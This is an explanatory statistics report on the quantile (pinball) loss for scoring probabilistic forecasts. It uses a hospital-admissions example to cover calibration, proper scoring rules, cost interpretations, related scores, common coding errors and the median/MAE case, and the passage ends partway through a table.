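# Quantile (pinball) loss for probabilistic forecasts

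## Quantile forecasts, prediction intervals and what a score must do

The quantile loss, or pinball loss, is a penalty for forecasts of the form "the outcome will fall at or below q with probability τ". It depends on how far the outcome landed from q, and on which side. Statisticians use it to judge forecasts in areas such as electricity demand, retail sales and epidemics. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) traces the underlying ideas to papers by Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). It also notes that the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the loss over 99 percentiles and that the M5 forecasting competition used a scaled version.

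### A forecast in three numbers

Suppose a hospital manager planning next week's staffing asks a forecaster how many patients will need admission. The forecaster answers that there is a 10% chance of 80 admissions or fewer, a 50% chance of 100 or fewer, and a 90% chance of 130 or fewer.

The three numbers come from a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities that the forecaster assigns to every possible value of the outcome, y. This distribution can be described by its cumulative distribution function, F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x or less. Here F(80) = 0.1, F(100) = 0.5 and F(130) = 0.9. Conversely, the quantile at level τ is the value q at which F reaches the probability τ. The forecaster's quantile at level 0.9 is 130, and the quantile at level 0.5, the median, is 100. Because admissions are whole numbers, F rises in steps and may skip τ.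 The quantile is then usually defined as the smallest value at which F is at least τ.

Two quantiles make a prediction interval. The interval from 80 to 130 leaves out 10% of the probability at each end, so it should contain the outcome 80% of the time. An interval that leaves out equal probability at each end is called a *central* prediction interval. If it leaves out a total probability α (0.2 for the hospital), it runs from the quantile at level α/2 to the quantile at level 1 − α/2, and its nominal coverage is 1 − α. Other intervals, such as the one from zero to the quantile at level 0.8, also have an 80% chance of containing the outcome but are not central. Bracher and colleagues leave non-central intervals aside because scoring them raises conceptual problems.

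The hospital's interval is lopsided, reaching 20 below the median and 30 above. Real forecasts of admissions often have this shape, since an outbreak has more room to grow than to shrink. For example, *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), put new national hospital admissions for the week ending October 24 at about 3,600, with an interval from 2,500 to 5,800. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), issued on December 2, gave an interval of 14,200 to 53,300 admissions for the week ending December 19, with the upper end nearly four times the lower. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, hospitals have used admission forecasts to buy equipment, schedule elective procedures and arrange surge staffing. The interval can matter more than the central figure for these decisions, because managers need to know how high admissions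 could go.

### Why forecasters submit quantiles

Organisers ask for a set of quantiles, such as three or 23, mostly for practical reasons, although a full predictive distribution contains more information. Teams in earlier forecasting contests for influenza and dengue gave a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, such as 0–19 cases and 20–39 cases. That works if the organisers can guess the range of outcomes beforehand. In the first months of COVID-19 nobody could, because counts differed enormously between places and changed quickly. Teams were also working under time pressure. Covering the whole country with bins narrow enough for a small state would have taken far too many bins.

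The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up with CDC in April 2020, collected forecasts as quantiles. The organisers fixed the probabilities and each team supplied the values, so the same short list of levels worked for ten deaths or ten thousand. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, call quantiles an efficient way to store distributions over a wide range of outcomes. This efficiency mattered because by May 2022 the Hub held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. The Hub took up to 23 quantiles per forecast for deaths and hospitalisations, but seven for cases, which teams could also forecast for more than 3,000 counties.

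Cramer and colleagues name two limitations of the quantile format. Quantiles don't describe the shape of the tails beyond the outermost levels. The hospital's forecaster has put 10% of the probability above 130, but a reader can't tell from the three numbers whether that means 140 or 400. Quantiles also don't show how outcomes move together. A manager with two hospitals may have a good interval for each and still not know whether both are likely to fill up in the same week.

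Quantile forecasts are also harder to score, because they need a score that can be computed from the quantiles alone. The logarithmic score, long the standard in epidemic forecasting, is the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the value that occurred, which can't be calculated from a handful of quantiles. An analyst could interpolate between the quantiles, but would have to assume a shape for the tails beyond the outermost ones. Bracher and colleagues point out that outcomes would regularly fall in those tails. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, 2% of outcomes will fall outside its 98% interval, which across more than 50 states and territories means about one a week, and these outcomes weigh heavily in an average log score.

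### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The most obvious check on prediction intervals is empirical coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If the hospital receives an 80% interval every week for 50 weeks and 43 outcomes fall inside, empirical coverage is 86%, six percentage points above the nominal level. The coverage of a single quantile is the share of outcomes at or below it, which should be close to 90% for the quantile at level 0.9.

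Coverage is one aspect of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, so it depends only on the forecasts. A forecaster can measure the sharpness of next week's forecast today from the width of the interval (50 admissions in the example), but needs the outcomes to assess calibration.

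Neither coverage nor width alone is enough to rank forecasters. An interval from zero to infinity covers every outcome but is useless. Issuing it every week gives 100% coverage instead of the target 80%, but a forecaster can hit the target by issuing it in four weeks out of five and the interval from 0 to 0 in the fifth. As long as the hospital admits at least one patient every week, coverage will be exactly 80%, without the forecaster knowing anything about admissions. Width alone fails because the narrowest possible interval is a single point, so a forecaster who always names one will rank first on width and nearly always miss.

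Overwide intervals also appear in honest work. In *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) compared forecasting models on a monthly series of airline passenger numbers. Two models covered every outcome, but their intervals were so wide that they did badly on the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width. The model with the best interval score covered 91.67% of outcomes, or eleven of the twelve months in the test period. A difference of one month is weak evidence about any model's calibration.

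Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation with far more data, and it shows how little coverage can reveal even then. In each of 10,000 rounds the computer drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four artificial forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and issued the same long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every time.
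- The unfocused forecaster knew μ but blended the correct distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, also knew μ but picked at random among three faulty forecasts: one too high, one too low and one too spread out.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
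|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The coverage figures are nearly the same for all four forecasters, and on the 50% interval the unfocused forecaster comes closer to the target than the ideal one. The widths differ more, and the climatological forecaster's 90% interval is over 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's. The last column gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a score for whole distributions that is closely related to the pinball loss. It ranks the forecasters in the same order as width does. Width can be trusted here only because all four have roughly the right coverage, since a forecaster who named a single point each time would have the narrowest intervals, with zero width.

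Gneiting and colleagues draw from this the principle that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. This is a reasonable goal, but it does not settle most actual comparisons. Suppose one forecaster covers 80% of outcomes with intervals 50 wide, and another covers 76% with intervals 40 wide. The second may be sharper and slightly unlucky, or may be overconfident. Ranking them requires a decision about how much extra width is acceptable to avoid a miss, and a score fixes that trade-off in advance.

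### Proper scores, and how to game the others

Some ways of trading width against misses reward a forecaster for misreporting. A natural-looking score for the hospital's 80% interval is its width plus a fixed penalty of 50 whenever the outcome falls outside, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes the quantiles are 80 and 130 and reports them has an expected score of 60, made up of 50 for the width and 10 for misses (a 20% chance of a penalty of 50). If the same forecaster instead reports the interval from 100 to 100, the width is zero and the outcome almost always falls outside, so the expected score is at most 50.

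A larger penalty only moves the problem. With 500 for a miss, collapsing the interval no longer pays, but stretching it does. Each extra admission at the upper end adds 1 to the width and saves 500 times the probability of that value, which is worth doing whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 500. With a tenth of the distribution above 130, the values just past 130 almost certainly do exceed it. So the forecaster will report something wider than an 80% interval and label it 80%. (The interval score escapes this by making the penalty grow with the distance of the miss, at a rate tied to α.)

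A score is *proper* if this cannot happen: whatever the forecaster believes, reporting exactly that gives the best expected score. In symbols, write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when the outcome is y, and let G be the distribution the forecaster believes in. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a Python package, gives the condition as

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every alternative forecast F,

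where E is the average over outcomes Y drawn from G. The score is *strictly* proper if equality holds only when F is G. A score that uses three quantiles cannot be strictly proper for whole distributions, since any two distributions that share those quantiles receive the same score. It can still make the honest three quantiles the best ones to report.

Under a proper score, forecasters cannot expect to do better on average by reporting an interval other than the one they believe. In any one week, though, an overly narrow forecast of 118 to 122 admissions may score better than an honest 80 to 130 if admissions happen to be 120.

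Some forecasting contests have used improper scores. Until its 2018/2019 edition, FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, used a "multibin" version of the log score, on which higher is better. It took the log of the total probability assigned to the correct bin and to neighbouring bins within a set tolerance, on the grounds that a near miss is good enough in practice. Suppose the tolerance is one bin and a forecaster believes that three adjacent bins have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. An honest report scores log(1) = 0 if the middle bin is correct and log(0.75) ≈ −0.29 if either outer bin is, for an expected score of about −0.14. The forecaster can do better by claiming to be certain of the middle bin, because all three outcomes then score 0, the highest possible score.

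The ordinary log score is proper, but FluSight truncated it at −10 so that a team would not score minus infinity when an outcome it had given zero probability occurred. Bracher and colleagues note that the truncation makes this score improper too. If the outcome falls in a bin given a probability below about 1 in 22,000, the score is −10 whatever the exact probability, so a forecaster who believes a bin's probability is that small can improve their expected score by moving it to other bins. This incentive to misreport is much weaker than with the multibin score.

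### Conventions, and the factor of two

In the rest of this report, lower scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work uses this convention, but that an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery treated higher scores as better. The letter τ stands for a quantile level and α for the probability left outside a central interval, so the 95% interval has α = 0.05 and runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile.

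With counts, it also matters whether an outcome equal to the quantile is covered. This report treats it as covered, in line with the Hub's definition of a quantile. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2026), a guide to a widely used R package, counts only outcomes strictly smaller than the quantile. The two definitions disagree if the hospital admits exactly 130 patients.

The most troublesome difference is a factor of two. "Pinball loss" will always mean the unscaled loss, and "quantile score" will mean twice that. The literature is less tidy. Suppose the hospital admits 150 patients, 20 more than its quantile of 130 at level 0.9:

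| Where | Name | Value for this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Besher and colleagues | Pinball loss | 18 |
| Bracher and colleagues | Quantile score | 36 |
| Bosse | "Quantile score, also called pinball loss" | 36 |
| Besher and colleagues | ρ-risk (doubled, then divided by the size of the outcome) | 0.24 |

The factor of two doesn't matter when the same code scores every forecaster in a comparison, because doubling all the scores doesn't change their order. But comparing scores from different papers can make a model appear to have halved its error when only the factor differs. As Bosse's wording shows, the name doesn't reliably identify which version was used. A single median forecast is enough to check what a piece of software computes. If the median is 100 and the outcome is 110, the quantile score is 10 and the pinball loss is 5.

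## Computing the loss for one quantile

The pinball loss multiplies the distance between forecast and outcome by a weight that depends on which side the outcome fell. For a forecast q at level τ and an outcome y, it is

L(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and

L(q, y) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At level 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for each admission above the forecast and 0.1 for each admission below it. When the outcome equals the forecast, both cases of the formula give zero, so the loss, unlike coverage, doesn't depend on which case includes ties.

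An indicator puts both cases on one line. Write 1{y < q} for a quantity that equals 1 if y is below q and 0 otherwise. Then

L(q, y) = (1{y < q} − τ)(q − y).

For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, the loss is (1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome y is below the forecast and τ(y − q) if it is above. Programmers often write the loss as the larger of τ(y − q) and (τ − 1)(y − q), which gives the same number without a condition.

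The loss plotted against the outcome is a V with its tip at the forecast. The two arms are equally steep at level 0.5, and the V tilts at other levels. At level 0.9, the right arm rises by 0.9 per admission and the left arm by 0.1. If we instead hold the outcome fixed and plot the loss against the forecast, the V is mirrored, and the steep arm is on the left because forecasts below the outcome incur a larger loss at this level.

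The hospital's three forecasts from the previous section give these losses:

| Level | Forecast | Loss if 140 are admitted | Loss if 110 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

With 140 admissions, the forecast at level 0.1 missed by 60 and the forecast at level 0.9 missed by 10, yet the loss is smaller at 0.1. A quantile at level 0.1 should lie below most outcomes, often far below, so the loss gives little weight to the amount by which an outcome exceeds it. Losses can therefore be used to compare two forecasters at the same level, but when one forecaster's losses differ between levels, the smaller loss doesn't necessarily indicate the better forecast.

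### Why the true quantile has the lowest expected loss

Reporting the true quantile gives the lowest expected loss, although another forecast may score better in a particular week. The forecaster can calculate the expected loss before the outcome is known.

Suppose the forecaster considers raising a forecast from q to q + 1. If admissions turn out to be q or fewer, which has probability F(q), the loss goes up by 1 − τ. If they turn out higher, the loss goes down by τ. The expected change is therefore

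(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

At level 0.9, if a forecaster assigns an 80% probability to 120 or fewer admissions, raising the forecast from 120 to 121 changes the expected loss by 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If the probability of 140 or fewer is 95%, raising the forecast from 140 to 141 adds 0.05. Raising the forecast q reduces the expected loss as long as F(q), the probability of q or fewer admissions, is below 0.9, so the best forecast is the first q at which F(q) reaches 0.9.

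The result for continuous outcomes is the same. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gets it by splitting the expected loss into the part from outcomes above q and the part from outcomes below:

If the outcome Y has distribution F, the expected loss of forecasting q for the τ-quantile is E L(q, Y) = τ ∫_{y > q} (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{y < q} (q − y) dF(y).

Differentiating with respect to q gives −τ(1 − F(q)) from the upper part and (1 − τ)F(q) from the lower part. (Moving the boundary between them adds nothing, because the loss there is zero.) The sum is again F(q) − τ. Since F never decreases, the slope is negative to the left of the quantile and positive to the right, so the expected loss falls and then rises, with its minimum where F(q) = τ. If F jumps over τ without taking that value, the slope changes sign at the jump, so the minimum is there.

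The proof holds for a distribution of any shape, provided the outcome has a finite mean. Otherwise, the expected loss can be infinite whatever the forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) includes this condition and cites textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Ferguson (1967) for the result.

That paper also distinguishes two terms that the literature often mixes. A score for a single number, such as a quantile, is *consistent* if the true value of that number gives the lowest expected score. The word "proper" applies only to scores for whole distributions. Reading the quantile off a predictive distribution and scoring it with a consistent score gives a proper score for the distribution, though many authors call the pinball loss itself proper.

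### Fitting a constant to past outcomes

The same arithmetic works on past data, with the share of outcomes at or below q in place of F(q). For example, we can look for a single value q that minimizes the total loss at τ = 0.8 over the five outcomes 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43.

| q | Loss from outcomes below q | Loss from outcomes above q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 33.6 | 34 |
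| 15 | 1.6 | 26.4 | 28 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 18.4 | 23 |
| 30 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 23 |
| 43 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

When q is between 15 and 20, three outcomes lie below it and two above. Raising q by one unit adds 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the total loss and subtracts 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the total falls by 1 per unit, from 28 at q = 15 to 23 at q = 20. When q is between 20 and 43, four outcomes lie below it and one above, so each unit adds 0.8 and subtracts 0.8, and the total stays at 23.

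The tie follows from the definition of a quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* uses a general definition in which q is a quantile at level τ if the probability strictly below q is at most τ and the probability at or below q is at least τ. Every value from 20 to 43 meets that definition here. The usual convention picks the smallest, 20. The default quantile functions in R and in Python's NumPy library interpolate and return 24.6, which gives the same loss. In the hospital forecast, 130 and 131 also have the same expected loss if the probability of 130 admissions or fewer is exactly 0.9.

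A slight change of level removes a tie like this one, but the unique minimizer jumps from 20 at τ = 0.79 to 43 at τ = 0.81. The jump is this large because five outcomes give very little information about where the upper quantiles lie.

In every case, the share of outcomes strictly below the fitted value is at most τ, and the share at or below it is at least τ. When there are many distinct outcomes, the two shares are nearly equal, so about a share τ of the outcomes falls below a constant fitted with the pinball loss. Whether a value minimises the total loss depends only on how many outcomes are below, at and above it, so a forecast of 20 would still have minimised the total if the largest outcome had been 430 instead of 43.

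### From regression to forecast evaluation

A forecaster usually wants the quantile to depend on other variables, such as last week's admissions. Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the minimisation that yields a sample quantile to a linear model. The analyst chooses an intercept and slopes, instead of one constant, to minimise the total pinball loss. This method, called quantile regression, made the loss a standard tool in statistics.

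Koenker traces the idea of getting quantiles from an asymmetric linear loss back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. Boscovich fitted lines by minimising absolute errors in the eighteenth century, and Laplace did so later. But Koenker knows of nobody before the mid-1970s who saw any point in regression for quantiles other than the median.

Koenker and Bassett started from the share-below property. Suppose a linear model has p coefficients, including an intercept, and no more than p observations lie exactly on any one fitted line or plane. Then the number N of outcomes strictly below the fit satisfies N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n, where n is the number of observations. With 100 weeks of data, an intercept and one slope, a fit at level 0.9 has 88, 89 or 90 outcomes strictly below it. This suggested to them that the fitted lines were the counterparts of sample quantiles. Working out the statistical precision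 of the fitted lines took longer. Their first formula summed over subsets of the observations and was of little practical use until they showed that it approaches a normal distribution in large samples.

The bound is guaranteed only for the data used for fitting, but it can carry over well to new data. In *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026) took an existing neural network that estimates tree heights from satellite images. Its developers had trained it with the Huber loss, which squares small errors and treats large ones linearly. On a test set of about 49,000 laser measurements, its estimates were at or above the measured height 58% of the time. The researchers then trained the network's final layers further with the pinball loss at level 0.5, and the share fell to 50%. The mean absolute error stayed at 1.90 metres, so the change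 of loss seems to have removed a tendency to overestimate without reducing the average size of the errors.

The loss was used to fit models before it was used to judge forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) credits Koenker and Machado (1999), Taylor (1999) and Theis (2005) with proposing it as a measure of how well a model fits past data or forecasts new data. This was a small step, because the property that makes the true quantile the best fit also makes it the best forecast to report.

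The loss has many names because several fields took it up separately. Econometricians often call it the check loss, after the shape of its graph, or the tick loss. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) calls it the asymmetric piecewise linear loss and gives "tick-loss" and "quantile loss" as alternatives. It is also called "linlin" (for linear on both sides) and "hinge", although in machine learning "hinge loss" normally means a different function used for classification.

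### The level as a ratio of costs

The weights τ and 1 − τ also have a meaning in money, which comes from a standard exercise in operations research called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor must order papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Each paper short costs u in lost profit, and each paper left over costs o. If the order is q and demand is y, the day's cost is u(y − q) when demand exceeds the order and o(q − y) when it doesn't. That is the pinball loss multiplied by u + o, with

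τ = u / (u + o).

Multiplying by a constant doesn't change where the minimum is, so the order with the lowest average cost is the quantile of demand at this level. Suppose the newsvendor buys papers for 1 and sells them for 4, and unsold copies are worthless. A missed sale costs 3 and an unsold copy costs 1, so τ is 0.75, and the best order is the number that demand will not exceed on three days out of four. If the publisher buys unsold copies back for 0.75, each one costs the newsvendor only 0.25. τ then rises to 3/3.25, or about 0.92, and the newsvendor should order more.

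Suppose each patient beyond the hospital's planned capacity costs $900 in agency staff and each unused place costs $100. Then τ is 0.9, and the manager should plan for 130 admissions. If 140 arrive, the pinball loss is 9. Multiplying it by $1,000, the sum of the two unit costs, gives $9,000, the cost of ten extra patients at $900 each. If the two unit costs were equal, the manager should plan for the median, 100.

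The formula also gives the cost ratio that a quantile level implies. At level τ, a unit of shortage is τ/(1 − τ) times as costly as a unit of surplus, so planning for the 0.99 quantile treats a shortage as 99 times as costly. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, likewise interprets the level as a sign of the relative costs of forecasting too low and too high. An organiser who scores forecasts at level 0.9 adopts a ratio of nine to one, whether or not anyone's actual costs have that ratio.

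An analyst can forecast the distribution of demand and then calculate the order from it, or can choose the ordering rule that would have cost least on past data. Open Forecasting's *An Integrated Method for Estimation and Optimisation* describes work by Congzheng Liu and colleagues showing that the second approach is equivalent to quantile regression when the rule is linear.

All of this depends on costs rising in proportion to the size of the miss. A hospital might handle three more patients than planned with overtime, but thirty more might force it to turn ambulances away, at a far higher cost per patient. When the cost per unit grows this way, the cheapest plan generally isn't the quantile at level u/(u + o).

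### Other scores that reward the true quantile

Some costs lead to the same quantile even though they are not proportional to the forecast error. Gneiting's *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* gives the example of a wind farm that must forecast wind speed. If the wind is stronger than forecast, the operator has surplus power and can only sell it at a loss. If it is weaker, the operator must buy the shortfall on the spot market. Both costs are proportional to the difference between forecast and actual power, and power grows with the cube of the wind speed until the turbines reach their limit, at 20 metres per second in the example.

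A forecast of 10 metres per second followed by a speed of 12 leaves a difference in power of 12³ − 10³ = 728 units. A forecast of 16 followed by 18 leaves 1,736, more than twice as much for the same error in speed. A forecast of 21 followed by 25 leaves no difference, because the turbines are already at their limit. The best forecast is still the quantile of wind speed at the level that the two costs imply. Power never falls as wind speed rises, so the speed that the wind stays at or below with probability τ corresponds to the power that output stays at or below with probability τ.

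The general form of such a score is

L(q, y) = (1{y < q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)),

where g is any function that never decreases. In the wind example g converts speed into power, and the pinball loss is the case g(x) = x. Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2005 (their Theorem 6.1) that every score of this kind is proper for the quantile. They wrote it as a reward, with an extra term h(y) that can be any function of the outcome. The forecaster has no influence over that term, so it doesn't affect what is worth reporting.

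When g is smooth, the slope of the expected loss is g′(q)(F(q) − τ), where g′ is the slope of g. Since g′ is never negative, the expected loss still falls below the quantile and rises above it, except where g is flat. There the expected loss is also flat, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one value to another, as with wind forecasts above 20 metres per second. The true quantile is the only best answer when g is strictly increasing, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) defines the family with this requirement.

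Cervera and Muñoz asked in 1996 whether scores with a linear g were the only proper ones for quantiles. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem showed that they are not, but left open whether other forms exist. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* combines results by Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) to show that, under mild regularity conditions, a score is consistent for a quantile if and only if it has the form above. The paper calls these scores generalized piecewise linear.

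*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every member of the family is a weighted mixture of simple scores, each of which depends on a single threshold. In the hospital example, the thresholds can be beds. A manager who plans for 130 admissions prepares beds 1 to 130. Suppose the quantile level is 0.9. If 140 patients arrive, beds 131 to 140 were needed but not ready, and each of these ten beds adds 0.9 to the loss, for a total of 9. If 110 arrive, beds 111 to 130 were ready but not needed, and each of these twenty beds adds 0.1, for a total of 2. These totals are the pinball losses from the first table.

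The pinball loss gives every bed the same weight. Another choice of g gives bed number k the weight g(k) − g(k − 1). If the hospital has 120 ordinary beds and has to open a new ward for any more, it might give bed 121 and every bed after it three times the weight. A forecaster who knows the true quantile should report it under either weighting, but the choice of weighting may change how other forecasters rank.

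Equal weighting also distinguishes the pinball loss mathematically from other scores for a quantile. Suppose 20 patients with planned operations are certain to arrive, and the hospital decides to include them in both forecast and outcome. A forecast of 130 becomes 150, an outcome of 140 becomes 160, and the pinball loss is still 9. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) proves that the pinball loss is essentially the only strictly consistent score for a quantile that stays the same when forecast and outcome shift by the same amount, apart from multiplying it by a constant or adding a term that depends only on the outcome. The shift makes no difference only if g rises by the same amount over any two stretches of equal length, so g must be a straight line. Squared error is likewise essentially the only such score for the mean, as Savage showed in 1971.

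Changing the unit of measurement, say from patients to hundreds of patients, divides every pinball loss by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Several other members of the family also keep their rankings, so this property doesn't single out the pinball loss. One of them takes g to be the logarithm, so its loss depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. At level 0.9, a forecast of 13 with an outcome of 14 and a forecast of 130 with an outcome of 140 both score about 0.067 under this loss, while their pinball losses are 0.9 and 9.

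The pinball loss is the natural choice if an error of ten patients matters equally at hospitals of any size. It's also a reasonable default when nobody knows how much different errors matter, and it is conveniently in the same units as the outcome. An organiser who knows that some thresholds matter more can instead use a score that weights them more heavily, without giving forecasters a reason to misreport.

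### Coding errors

The formula is short, but it is easy to get wrong. Two test cases expose the most common mistakes. For a forecast of 130 at level 0.9:

| Version of the code | Outcome 140 | Outcome 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pinball loss | 9 | 2 |
| τ and 1 − τ swapped | 1 | 18 |
| Doubled (the quantile score) | 18 | 4 |
| Sign reversed | −9 | −2 |

Swapping τ and 1 − τ is the most damaging mistake, because the losses still look sensible. A model trained at level 0.9 with the weights swapped learns the quantile at level 0.1. The same thing happens if the programmer passes the forecast and the outcome to a function in the wrong order, or computes the error as q − y where the formula expects y − q. A test at the median can't detect any of these mistakes, since both weights are 0.5 there. It is more reliable to fit a constant to data at level 0.9 and check that about 90% of the outcomes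 lie below it.

Experts make the same mistake in print. Koenker writes that roughly τn of the residuals (outcome minus fitted value) in a quantile regression will be positive and (1 − τ)n negative, but these counts are reversed, as the bound on N a few lines later in the same paper implies.

A reversed sign often comes from mixing conventions. Under Gneiting and Raftery's convention, the pinball loss should be zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. But their 2005 technical report prints the inequality inside the indicator the wrong way round. As printed, the formula gives a reward of +1 for the outcome of 140 and +18 for 110, so a larger miss scores higher. Their general theorem, a few lines earlier, is correct and gives −9 and −2 respectively. In code, a reversed sign usually shows up quickly, because an optimiser that minimises the negative of the loss will push the forecast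 towards infinity.

A missing or extra factor of two usually comes from the difference in definitions described in the previous section. The help page for `quantile_score`, a function in the R package scoringutils, gives the doubled version. Its indicator formula is right, but the two-case version next to it lacks a pair of brackets. For the outcome of 110, copying the line for outcomes below the forecast gives 2 × 0.1 × 130 − 110 = −84 instead of the correct score of 4. By default, the function also weights each score by α/2. At level 0.9, the matching central interval has α = 0.2, so switching this weighting off makes the score ten times as large.

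Another mistake is to keep the weights but square the distances, perhaps to give the optimiser a smoother function. This gives a valid score for a different quantity, the *expectile*, which generalises the mean as a quantile generalises the median. For the outcomes 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43 at level 0.2, any value from 10 to 12 minimises the pinball loss. The value that minimises the squared version is about 15.1, which is above three of the five outcomes.

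## The median case and mean absolute error

At level 0.5 the two weights in the pinball loss are equal, so it makes no difference which side of the forecast the outcome falls on. Both cases of the formula become half the distance:

L(q, y) = 0.5 × |y − q|.

The quantile score is twice the pinball loss, so at the median it equals the absolute error, |y − q|. If the hospital's median forecast is 100 and 140 patients arrive, the absolute error is 40 and the pinball loss is 20. Averaging the absolute error over many forecasts gives the mean absolute error (MAE), one of the most common measures of forecast accuracy.

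### What the two measures share

For any set of median forecasts, the average pinball loss is half the MAE. Forecasters who forecast the same cases therefore rank in the same order on both measures, and the forecasts that minimise one also minimise the other. Percentage differences are the same too, so a forecaster whose MAE is 10% lower than a rival's also has a 10% lower pinball loss.

At the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so absolute differences between forecasters' scores also halve. This matters when someone adds the loss to another quantity. For example, many programmers train models on a loss plus a penalty for complexity. If they switch from MAE to the pinball loss without halving the penalty, the penalty's relative weight doubles, which may produce a different model.

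The factor of two can also mislead readers who compare studies. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) cites a quantile regression for British electricity prices whose median forecast had a pinball loss of £4.36 per megawatt-hour, and a machine-learning model with an MAE of £9.07. If the £4.36 is the unscaled loss, it corresponds to an MAE of £8.72, so the regression's error is only £0.35 lower, not less than half as large as the raw figures suggest. Even that difference means little, because the studies covered different periods and the regression forecast a blend of prices from two auctions.

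This conversion works only if the MAE is that of a median forecast. Doubling or halving the MAE of a mean forecast does not give the exact pinball loss of the median.

### Why the median minimises absolute error

The previous section's proof for a general level covers the median, but simple counting is enough to show that the median minimizes total absolute error. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one to the absolute error for each outcome at or below it and subtracts one for each outcome above it, as long as the step doesn't pass an outcome. The total therefore falls while more outcomes lie above the forecast than at or below it, and rises once most lie at or below it.

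For the outcomes 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43, the median is 15 and the mean is 20:

| Forecast | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1,218 |
| 12 | 44 | 1,038 |
| 15 (median) | 41 | 843 |
| 20 (mean) | 46 | 718 |
| 30 | 76 | 1,218 |

When the forecast is between 12 and 15, two outcomes lie at or below it and three lie above, so raising it by one unit lowers the total absolute error by one. Between 15 and 20, three outcomes lie at or below the forecast and two lie above, so raising it by one unit increases the total by one. With an even number of outcomes, any forecast between the two middle ones gives the same minimum total absolute error.

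The slope of squared error depends on how far the outcomes are from the forecast, as well as how many lie on each side. It is proportional to the sum of the differences between the forecast and the outcomes, which is zero at the mean. At the mean of 20, the three lower outcomes are below the forecast by 10, 8 and 5, a total of 23, and the outcome of 43 is above it by the same amount. If the largest outcome had been 430 instead of 43, the mean would have risen to 97.4 and the median would have stayed at 15.

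Median regression estimates the median from other variables by minimising the sum of absolute errors. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, call it the central special case of quantile regression. Edgeworth proposed it in 1888, dropping Boscovich's requirement that the errors average zero. According to Koenker, the proposal drew little interest until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the calculation as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers could solve.

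### Which number to report

A forecaster should report the median if the forecasts will be scored by MAE, and the mean if they will be scored by squared error. The two are equal for a symmetric distribution, but for a skewed one, the choice between them can determine how forecasts rank.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows this with a simulated asset whose value each day is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance σ². Most values are small and a few are very large. The variance changes from day to day, and three artificial forecasters predict the next value 100,000 times:

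| Forecaster | Forecast | MAE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | The true mean, σ² | 0.97 | 5.07 |
| Pessimist | Always 0.05 | 0.96 | 7.61 |
| Optimist | Always 5 | 4.35 | 22.73 |

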